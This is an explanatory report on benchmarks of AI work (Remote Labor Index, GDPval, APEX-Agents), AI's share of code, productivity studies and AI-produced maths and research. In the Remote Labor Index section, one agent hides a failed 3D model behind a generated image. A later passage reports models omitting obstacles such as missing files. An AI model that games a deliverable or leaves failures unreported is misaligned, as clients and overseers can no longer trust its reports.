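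The prices are also out of date, because they come mostly from the past five years, before agents could do any of this work. Clients will stop paying $200 for a logo once anyone can get it from a $5 program. There are already signs of this on Upwork. The Chinese outlet Huxiu reported in October 2026 that the company had told investors AI was reducing business in contracts of $500 or less, a range that includes the index's median project. A working paper by Siddiq and Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers until March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), they found that demand had fallen by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models, and that a freelancer's hourly rate had become a better predictor of who got hired. An agent that completed $60,000 worth of projects at the old prices would therefore probably earn much less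 for the same work today.

### Why agents fail

Mazeika and colleagues categorized the written reasons evaluators gave in about 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents. Of the agents' work, 45.6% was of poor quality, 35.7% had missing parts, 17.6% had damaged or unusable files, and 14.8% had inconsistencies between files. Some work had several of these problems. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Others produced childlike drawings made of basic shapes, or views of a house that looked different from one picture to the next.

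The agents did best at jobs that mostly involved sound, single images or text. They made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the backing music, designed logos and advertisements, and wrote reports. Manus made a pair of Halloween advertisements that evaluators accepted. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at making an interactive chart, which it could build entirely in code. The agents did badly at architecture, game development and 3D modelling, partly because they could not check their own work, which requires looking at a building from several sides or playing the game.

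The July models produced more complete work, but it was often still not good enough to sell. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Its design was far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone looked crude. GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and provide realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, so GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead.

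An evaluator who looked only at the picture would have missed the trick. This is also why the Center for AI Safety still pays people to judge the work. It built an AI judge and adjusted it until its acceptance rate on older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. On GPT-5.5, the AI judge accepted 17.9% of the work, while people accepted 6.3%. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overestimated the new ones. Human evaluators may have a milder form of the same problem. Mazeika and colleagues expected judging to take longer and evaluators to agree less as AI work improved, because obvious mistakes would become rarer.

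The Center found that agents' success on the index stayed level or rose slightly as projects took professionals longer. On coding tasks, by contrast, agents usually do worse the longer the task takes a person. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they cannot reliably write down the notes of a piece of music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

### Better models or better scaffolds

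The Center changed the scaffold when it tested the July models. It ran Claude models in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI, the coding agents their developers sell, and added the ability to operate a computer with mouse and keyboard. Each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, a powerful graphics processor when it needed one, and a budget of $50 ($150 for Fable 5), up from $30 in 2025. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out.

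The Center says the critic improved results, but it does not report testing an older model with the new scaffold, so the exact share of the rise from 4.17% to 8.3% that came from better models is unknown. At launch, GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked through typed commands and two when it operated the screen. The scaffold can matter, though a difference of two projects is weak evidence.

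The later gains probably came more from the models. Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 with the same kind of scaffold. Its budget was three times as large, but mainly because each token costs more. Fable 5.2 completed 56 more projects than Fable 5.1. The 24-hour limit still applied in November. If the rest of the setup was also unchanged, nearly all of that increase came from the model.

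### Clients, missing work and people who use AI

Agents in the index don't have to deal with clients who change their minds, ask for revisions or argue about the price. The index leaves out work that depends on dealing with a client, such as tutoring, and the agents are told not to ask questions. The projects are easier in one respect, because the professionals supplied the briefs after finishing the work, when they knew what a complete brief had to contain. But the agents also can't correct their work after feedback, which makes the projects harder. A freelancer who delivered a ring with crude prongs would hear about it and fix them, whereas an agent that did the same would fail the project.

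The selection of projects also affects the score. Video, 3D modelling and graphic design are among the largest categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, and excluded customer service, project management and mobile app development for other reasons. Adding the writing jobs would raise the automation rate, while adding jobs that require weeks of dealing with people might lower it. Fable 5.2's 41.3% is therefore not an estimate of how much remote work AI can do. The index has also had little outside scrutiny. Epoch AI rates it "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page.

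A more basic objection is that most clients can use both a person and an AI. A jeweller could take Fable 5's ring, correct the prongs and perhaps finish in a fraction of the usual time, but the index would still count the project as a failure. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects on the site had larger budgets and more hours of work. Both companies have an interest in that finding because they profit if freelancers use AI, but it does suggest that some clients are paying people to work with AI instead of replacing them.

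Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, accepts that many people will use AI to improve their own work but doubts that this will protect them for long. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models lead the index. He bets that AI systems are gaining economically useful abilities faster than people are finding new things they do better than AI. The index can measure only the gains in AI abilities, because its 240 projects are fixed and include no new work that people might invent.

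Fable 5.2 has also done less well outside the index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested it and five other models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

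## Producing professional documents: GDPval and blind comparison with experts

The Remote Labor Index mostly covers video, 3D models and design. Many people who work at a computer produce reports, spreadsheets and presentations instead, and OpenAI built a benchmark called GDPval to test that kind of work. The name comes from gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* introduced GDPval on 25 September 2025 as a way to track how well AI models could help people with real work.

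### How OpenAI chose the work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP, including finance, manufacturing and healthcare. From each sector, the researchers chose the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, could be done digitally. The tasks came from US Department of Labor lists, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, classified them. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations, which include registered nursing, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

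GDPval uses wages to choose which occupations to include, but gives each one the same number of tasks. It therefore solves only half of the weighting problem in Nilsson's employment test, because a large occupation counts no more than a small one.

The tasks come from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Fewer than one in ten of the professionals who applied were accepted. Each task has a written request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the finished work a professional produced. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote as an Excel file. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field reports into a single PDF about an insurance claim. At least three people reviewed each task.

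GDPval has 1,320 tasks. OpenAI published 220 of them, five for each occupation, and used these for its launch scores. Each takes a professional almost seven hours on average, which costs $361 at the median wage for the occupation.

### Grading without labels

The graders are professionals from the same occupation as the task. They see the request and the reference files, then rank two or more unlabeled deliverables. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. At launch, every model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model.

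GDPval's graders weren't told who had produced each document, but the style could still hint at the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. A grader with strong feelings about AI could have let these clues influence their judgments.

Graders also disagreed a lot. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. Agreement averaged 71%, compared with the 50% expected if each grader chose win or loss by coin toss. The verdict on any single deliverable is therefore unreliable, but averaging over many comparisons removes much of the noise.

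### How ties change the score

The win-or-tie rate is the share of blind comparisons in which graders rate the AI's work as good as or better than the professional's. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, gives the results for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%, for a win-or-tie rate of 74%. The standard version, set to reason at length, won 50%, tied 21% and lost 29%, for a rate of 71%. Pro's lead grows from three percentage points to ten when only wins are counted.

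Ties also push parity above 50% on the win-or-tie rate. If a model and a professional are equally good and tie in 21 of 100 comparisons, they split the other 79, so the model gets 39.5 wins and a win-or-tie rate of 60.5%. A model that scored 50% with that many ties would be clearly behind.

By this standard, GPT-5.2's 71% is a real lead. If OpenAI used the same 220 tasks as before, and each task counts as only one observation, the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 77%, entirely above 60.5%. It still matters which measure a chart uses, because Epoch AI's GDPval page shows wins alone by default.

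### From 47.6% to GDPval v2

The best model at launch was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. Patwardhan and colleagues said in the first version of the paper that it matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", which they later corrected to "just under half". Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Releases List of Work Tasks It Says ChatGPT Can Already Replace* that GPT-4o scored 13.7%. A competitor's model led OpenAI's published ranking, which makes it less likely that the company designed the test to flatter its own products.

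GPT-5.2 followed in December 2025. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that the model scored 70.9%, up from 38.8% for GPT-5, and that OpenAI called it the first model to reach expert level on well-specified tasks. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74%. OpenAI ran these tests itself with human experts as graders, but Brand and Burnham note that OpenAI hasn't stated how many people graded the later models.

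OpenAI has since developed GDPval v2, which uses longer pieces of work from real projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it did best of the models tested on GDPval v2 and scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes GDPval v2 as an internal test, so outsiders can't easily check the result. The 6.2-point gain doesn't show how either model compares with a professional, and it can't be added to the 74% from the original test because the tasks are different.

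### Why Artificial Analysis's scores are different

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, on the 220 public tasks. In the version that Brand and Burnham reviewed, Google's Gemini 3 Pro compared work from two AI models at a time and chose the better work. Artificial Analysis converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons, and one rated 400 points higher should win about 91%.

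These ratings compared models only with each other, so the gaps could have stayed the same even if every model had become much better. No professional's work was included, so the ratings couldn't give a win-or-tie rate against people. The second version uses professionals' work to anchor the scale, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. This makes the ratings easier to interpret, but they are still not percentages.

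The scaffold also differs. Artificial Analysis runs every model with the same software, while OpenAI tested Claude through Anthropic's website and gave its own models web search and a way to run code. The common scaffold makes the ranking fairer, though it may hold back a model that works better with its developer's tools. Because Claude Opus 4.6 was well ahead of GPT-5.2 on GDPval-AA, Brand and Burnham suggested that Opus 4.6 might have scored above 74% on OpenAI's test.

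An AI grader is cheap but may be biased. OpenAI built one from GPT-5, and it agreed with human graders 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than they agreed with each other. But agreement was lower for work by OpenAI's more capable models, and other researchers have found that models tend to favour their own output. The AI judge built for the Remote Labor Index also rated newer models far too highly.

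### Epoch AI's review of three benchmarks

Brand and Burnham compared GDPval with the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor. This is how the three stood on 13 February 2026:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 480 |
| Kind of work | Mostly research and writing | Mostly visual and multimedia | Banking, consulting and corporate law |
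| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Who grades | Human experts | Human evaluators | An AI model with a checklist |
| Top score | 74% | 4% | 30% |

An APEX-Agents task comes with a folder of files, many of which belong to other clients or unfinished projects. One task is to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European privacy law, and its folder also contains privacy laws from outside the EU. The agent has to find the relevant material without web access. About 90% of the answers are text, which an AI model checks against a list of facts.

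The 30% is hard to interpret. Mercor used language models to help make the tasks harder, so the tasks may be less typical of the work bankers and lawyers usually do. The scaffold also gave agents 79 tools to manage, and Brand and Burnham suspect that the same models would have done better by writing code instead.

They found problems with GDPval too. More than half of its tasks rely on web research, and about 5% are written as if a past event were still in the future. One of these tasks is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

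Brand and Burnham expect agents that score higher on all three to be more useful. But each task is self-contained, and the agent gets one request, can't ask anyone for clarification, and hands in one result. So they conclude that even very high scores wouldn't show that AI could take over whole professions. People would instead spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do.

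### What a catastrophic mistake costs

A win-or-tie rate doesn't distinguish a slightly dull report from one that recommends fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked a second group of experts to rate how bad GPT-5's losing work was. They rated about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. Another 26% was bad and unfit for use. Just under half was acceptable but worse than the professional's work, and the second group thought the remaining 23% was better than the professional's.

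GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so about one in 55 of all its deliverables was a catastrophic loss. A client who used everything without checking it would save about $360 per task, since running GPT-5 cost less than a dollar. A wrong diagnosis could easily cost more than $20,000. If catastrophic mistakes cost more than about that much on average, the client would lose money overall, even if all the other work were as good as a professional's.

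The second group rated only GPT-5's losses. Professionals also make terrible mistakes, and without a catastrophe rate for them, these ratings can't prove that GPT-5 was more dangerous than a person. They still show that a buyer needs to know more than how often a model wins.

The evidence on newer models is patchier. The Decoder reports that 6.2% of GPT-5.2's answers to a sample of real ChatGPT requests contained an error, down from 8.8% for GPT-5.1, but AI models did the checking, and most of these errors may have been trivial. In OpenAI's internal test of expensive business mistakes, such as deleting data or exposing confidential information, GPT-6 Astra caused unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. That could be a drop from 10% to 1.1% or from 1% to 0.11%, a difference that would matter a lot to a company deciding whether to give the model access to its customer records.

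A mistake does more damage if nobody knows about it. Clubic's *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex* reports that in two of OpenAI's tests, the GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file they had been asked to edit. OpenAI reduced the problem by adding instructions.

Some tests now account for how serious an error is. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, a single material factual error, such as an invented court case, reduces the main score for that assignment to zero. This scoring reflects how a judge would react to such an error better than a win-or-tie rate does.

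### Why models do so well on GDPval and so badly on freelance projects

Models matched or beat professionals in about three-quarters of GDPval comparisons, but Claude Fable 5, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index until November, completed only about one project in six. These results come from different dates. When GPT-5.2 Pro led GDPval in February 2026, the best score on the index was only 4%, so the gap between models of the same age was even larger. Fable 5.2 has since narrowed the gap by scoring 41.3% on the index in November.

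The same model, GPT-5, scored 38.8% on GDPval but less than 2% on the index, so differences in date can't explain away the gap.

GDPval's complete instructions make its tasks easier than real work. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length by leaving out details such as where to find data and how to format the result, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. But complete instructions don't explain the difference between results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index either, because the Remote Labor Index also gives agents a full brief and all the files they need.

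Length seems a more promising explanation and probably accounts for some of the gap, but not most of it. The freelance projects take people about four times as long on average as GDPval tasks. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. On the index, however, success stayed level or rose slightly with length. The top score on APEX-Agents was 30%, even though its tasks take only two hours.

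The index doesn't seem much stricter than GDPval, even though its evaluators know which work is the professional's and two out of three have to approve the AI's version. If graders judged independently, the two-out-of-three rule would lower GPT-5's 39% on GDPval only to about 34%. Knowing which work is the professional's doesn't seem to make the evaluators much harsher either, since the researchers' own check found no wrong rejections. GDPval is also strict, because a usable report still loses if the professional's is better. If the experts had only judged whether GPT-5's work was usable, about 82% would have passed, counting as passes the losses that the second group rated as acceptable or better.

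The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 did better on files than on plain text. It won 46% of comparisons on PDFs, 45% on Excel files and 48% on PowerPoint presentations, but only 14% on plain text. The Decoder suggests that neat formatting may win points even if the content is no better. The plain-text tasks also come from different occupations, so they may have been harder for Claude.

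A model can produce any of these office files by writing code, then check them by turning the pages into images. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to do this, the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared. Together with other changes to the instructions, this raised its win rate by about five points. The index's animations and buildings are much harder for an agent to check. Brand and Burnham point out that agents in the index's early tests also lacked some of the usual programs, because they used a Linux desktop, which doesn't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360.

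The kind of work therefore best explains most of the gap. Nobody appears to have graded the same deliverables under both sets of rules, which would show how much the stricter rules add to the gap.

### A well-specified task is not a job

Graders considered 89% of the GDPval tasks well specified, meaning that the request made clear what to produce and provided, or pointed to, what was needed to produce it. Tangermann reports that OpenAI has admitted real tasks are rarely "clearly defined with a prompt and reference files".

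A job also includes finding out what needs to be done. One GDPval task is to make a sales brochure for an estate agent, which is perhaps an afternoon's work. The agent also has to notice that a house isn't selling, persuade the owner to lower the price, and remember that the last buyer pulled out because of the roof. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on talking to other people, on a company's private software or on knowledge that nobody has written down. Its 220 public tasks cover 208 (14%) of the 1,470 tasks that the Department of Labor lists.

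Newer benchmarks test longer chains of steps. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of realistic office work, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a whole workflow. Neither benchmark compares the model's work with a professional's, so these scores are not win rates against people. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam. IBTimes UK describes the measure used for that result as giving partial credit, so a model may earn points for unfinished work that is of little use to a client.

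Even on well-specified tasks, somebody has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time for a professional who tries the model once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the time the model takes, R is the time needed to review its work, w is the chance that the work is good enough, and H is the time the professional needs to do the whole task. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109 minutes, w was 0.39 and H was 404 minutes. The total is about 360 minutes, so although GPT-5 produced a deliverable 90 times as fast as the professional, it made the work as a whole only 1.12 times as fast. If w were 1, the total would still be about 114 minutes, so even a model that never failed would make the work only about 3.5 times as fast, unless people learned to check it faster or trusted it enough to stop checking.

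## Producing code and research in quantity, and how much of it is accepted

Software companies also have to check what AI produces, on a larger scale. Google said in April 2026 that AI wrote 75% of its new code, and Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. These figures measure only quantity, and code is worth having only if it works, other programmers accept it and somebody uses the result.

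### What "written by AI" counts

Nobody outside the two companies appears to have checked their figures, and a company can measure AI's share of its code in several ways. It may count lines or whole changes, and it may include lines that a programmer accepted from an autocomplete tool or corrected after an agent wrote them. A line can count even if somebody deletes it a week later.

Outside estimates are lower, partly because they measure different things. Most come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a pull request asks colleagues to review changes and merge them into the main project. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that one agent, Claude Code, had signed or authored more than 5% of public commits by early 2026. This undercounts AI's share, because programmers also use other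 AI tools and many submit AI-written code under their own names. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests at 224 organisations with AI projects. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code in the language Python and estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the US.

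Daniotti and colleagues also estimated that AI had raised programmers' output by only 3.6%, which suggests that AI can write a large share of the code while adding little to the total. If American programmers used to write 100 functions a day, they would now produce 103.6, with AI writing 30 and people writing about 74. AI would have replaced about 26 functions that people used to write and added fewer than four. This calculation is rough because the researchers measured output in code contributions, not functions.

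### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. On the company's measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes engineers who had none, output rose by a factor of 2.31.

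By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The number without the label had fallen from about 21 per developer to about four. If it had stayed at 21, a 90% share would have meant a tenfold increase in total pull requests.

Other things changed at the company in those months, so AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. If the new target raised everyone's output by 10%, the subtraction removed that 10%. Their main estimate is that AI use at the level reached in April 2026 multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

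Even that number is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and productive people may use AI more. Two stricter methods, which compared each new user only with people who had not yet started, put the average gain at 14% and 18%, but neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with practice. That is plausible, but the size of the gain remains quite uncertain. The company was also close to an ideal case, with many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools. In its older projects, the gain was about 12% and could have been due to chance.

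Engineers with a numerical target might also split their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests they didn't, but this is weak evidence because coding agents tend to write longer code for the same job.

The company merged 91% of pull requests before the target and 85% by the end. Because developers were also opening more pull requests, the number that went unmerged rose from about two per developer each month to between six and seven. Reverts, in which programmers undo a change they have already merged, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, so there was no sudden collapse in quality.

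But merges were not quite comparable with earlier ones, because human review had not kept up with the volume of code. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before and only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Only 21% got a written comment from a human reviewer, down from 39%. An approval is better evidence of quality when the reviewer has read the code, but the merge rate counts all approvals equally. Counting reverts also misses faults that nobody has noticed yet.

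In the 224 organisations, people also reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often. They reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it. Among "fleet operators", the contributors whose work shows the most signs of automation, the review rate fell below 30%, though it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use.

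### From lines of code to downloads

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and tracked both commits and releases, which are new versions of software published for people to use. They found that AI tools raised the number of commits by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%.

These totals add up separate estimates for three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types, raised commits by 36%. Agents that work alongside a programmer added 109%, and agents that work alone on an assigned task added 34%. Agents that work alone cannot publish a release, so the 30% rise in releases excludes them. Without them, commits rose by 145%, still almost five times the rise in releases.

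The table gives the measured increases for the first two generations, and the increases that a formula fitted by Demirer and colleagues predicts for autocomplete.

| What is counted | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, formula | Agents alongside a programmer, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | starting point | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% |
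| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% |

The formula treats software as a chain of stages, each of which combines the previous stage's output with human effort. More code is a poor substitute for people to test and review it. If the previous stage produces G times as much as before and human effort stays the same, the next stage produces this many times as much:

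(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, which the formula converts to a factor of 1.54 for files. Applying the formula again to 1.54 gives a factor of 1.30 for commits, and after three more stages, releases rise by 9.1%. If the supply of code were unlimited, the first term of the formula would disappear, and files would rise by a factor of only 1.59 and releases by 9.5%. In this model, an AI tool that improved only at writing code would have almost no further effect on what reaches users.

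The close fit is not strong evidence for the theory, because Demirer and colleagues fitted two parameters to five measurements. The agents also did better than the formula predicts. They can do some of the later work, such as opening a pull request, so the bottleneck moves as they take over more stages.

The evidence that AI caused the extra commits is fairly good. Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI unnoticed. The two groups' activity followed similar trends before adoption. However, people may pick up new tools when they start a busy project, which would also raise their commits. To check this, the researchers ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found a lasting rise of 23%. Even if busy projects caused that whole rise, they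 would explain only about a fifth of the 109% rise for agents.

The 180% figure is less representative of full-time programmers. It averages each person's percentage change, so going from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain. For the most active quarter of developers, the three effects add up to 90%.

More software is reaching the public. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, and new extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 to 13,000. But the total use of each month's new iPhone apps over their first three months did not increase, so the average new app now gets at most half as much use as before. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. People also have limited time for apps, so total use could stay flat even if the new ones were excellent. The data exclude software that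 companies build for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

Similarly, a 2026 study by Reimers and Waldfogel, cited by Demirer and colleagues, found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality declined. AI's share of new web pages is harder to establish because the author of a page is rarely stated, so researchers must rely on software that guesses from the style.

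### Mathematical proofs by the hundred

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

Because a machine checks Lean proofs, nobody has to search them for a false step. People still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the intended problem, and judge whether the result is new and important. Doing this for 722 manuscripts is a lot of work for specialists who have their own research to do.

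Mathematicians' reactions to an earlier and much smaller release show why the work is necessary. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and said that each result solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. One concerned soficity, a property of groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry. Scientific American reports that this result was less novel than it first appeared, because its key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called it "creative and at the same time elementary". If the proof is correct, the result is a real contribution, and human mathematicians also combine other people's ideas. But it is weaker evidence of an intellectual leap than solving a problem on which people had made no recent progress.

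Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find the ten solutions would cost about $2,000 in total. That excludes the time of the people who then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. OpenAI also calls the ten a selection, so they don't show how often the model succeeds. Ten successes in twelve attempts would be astonishing, but if the model made 5,000 attempts, a mathematician could not rely on it for any particular problem.

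First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, gives a proper success rate because it had a fixed set of ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that leading experts set the problems and had already solved them. OpenAI's model attempted all ten. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, experts' feedback suggested that at least five attempts were correct, but one that OpenAI had been confident about was wrong. Newer models would probably do better, but five out of ten is still more informative about reliability than 722 out of an unknown number.

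### Two research papers that experts rejected

Most research has no automatic checker like Lean. The usual test is peer review, in which other researchers recommend whether to publish a paper, and AI-written papers have occasionally passed. In 2025, workshop reviewers scored one of three papers by the AI Scientist-v2 system above the acceptance threshold. But passing review depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer who can generate papers cheaply could therefore submit a hundred and announce only the few that were accepted.

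Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a stricter test. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's input data has changed in character. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

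The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and most wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first attempts, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents asked AI reviewers for criticism and got many of the objections the human experts later raised. They responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Both spent less than half of their model budget and exceeded the conference's page limit.

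Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach. But some of the faults, such as breaking the page limit, aren't a matter of taste. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in similar ways, except that it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

A bigger problem is that nobody gave a human researcher the same question and six days. The original authors had months, and a good doctoral student might also have produced a weak paper in six days. The experiment therefore shows that the agents fell short of publishable research, but not how far they were below a person working to the same deadline. Kirgis and colleagues also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

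Models can solve open problems in mathematics but can't write an acceptable paper about language models. This is partly because OpenAI chose which proofs to announce, while Kirgis and colleagues reported every run. The tasks also differ, since a mathematical problem usually comes with an exact statement of what would solve it, while the agents in this experiment had to decide for themselves what evidence would be convincing.

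### How much human labour AI saves

At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers were active on slightly more days, an average of 15.2 in April 2026 compared with 14.1 a month before the target. Each pull request took about half as many active days, 0.34 instead of 0.67, but the company used the time saved to make more changes instead of giving people time off. Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) reports a similar result from an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 workers, where AI raised output without reducing the amount of work.

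Employers could instead choose to hire fewer people. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer told Eastwood that an obvious first step is to make teams smaller, and that companies can then move people to the later stages where work piles up. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) contains a hint that some are hiring less. In a sample of 25,000 American firms, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Across all ages the difference is small, with growth of 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. Researchers disagree about the cause. One study attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work, and another found the same pattern by age in Denmark but no link to whether a firm encouraged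 its staff to use AI.

The economy as a whole shows little sign of a transformation. The Stanford lab tracks 12 indicators of explosive growth driven by AI. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of it, three mild evidence and two strong evidence. One of those two is the share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, which was already rising long before language models. Total factor productivity, the part of economic output that extra workers and equipment don't explain, is growing no faster than in recent years. AI could still be saving a good deal of labour in software, because savings far short of explosive growth might not show up in these figures.

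AI's share of the code at Anthropic would let the company build the same products with a fifth of its programmers only if writing code were their whole job and nobody had to check the AI's work. The case for human-level ability would be much stronger if a company's staff spent 80% fewer hours in total on specifying, reviewing and repairing software, while customers used the software as much as before and found no more faults.

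## Predicting the next word and conversing like a person

Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, and people are worse at this than even small models. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, paid 60 people $30 an hour to guess the most likely next token in text from ordinary web pages. After each guess, they saw the right answer and guessed the token after it.

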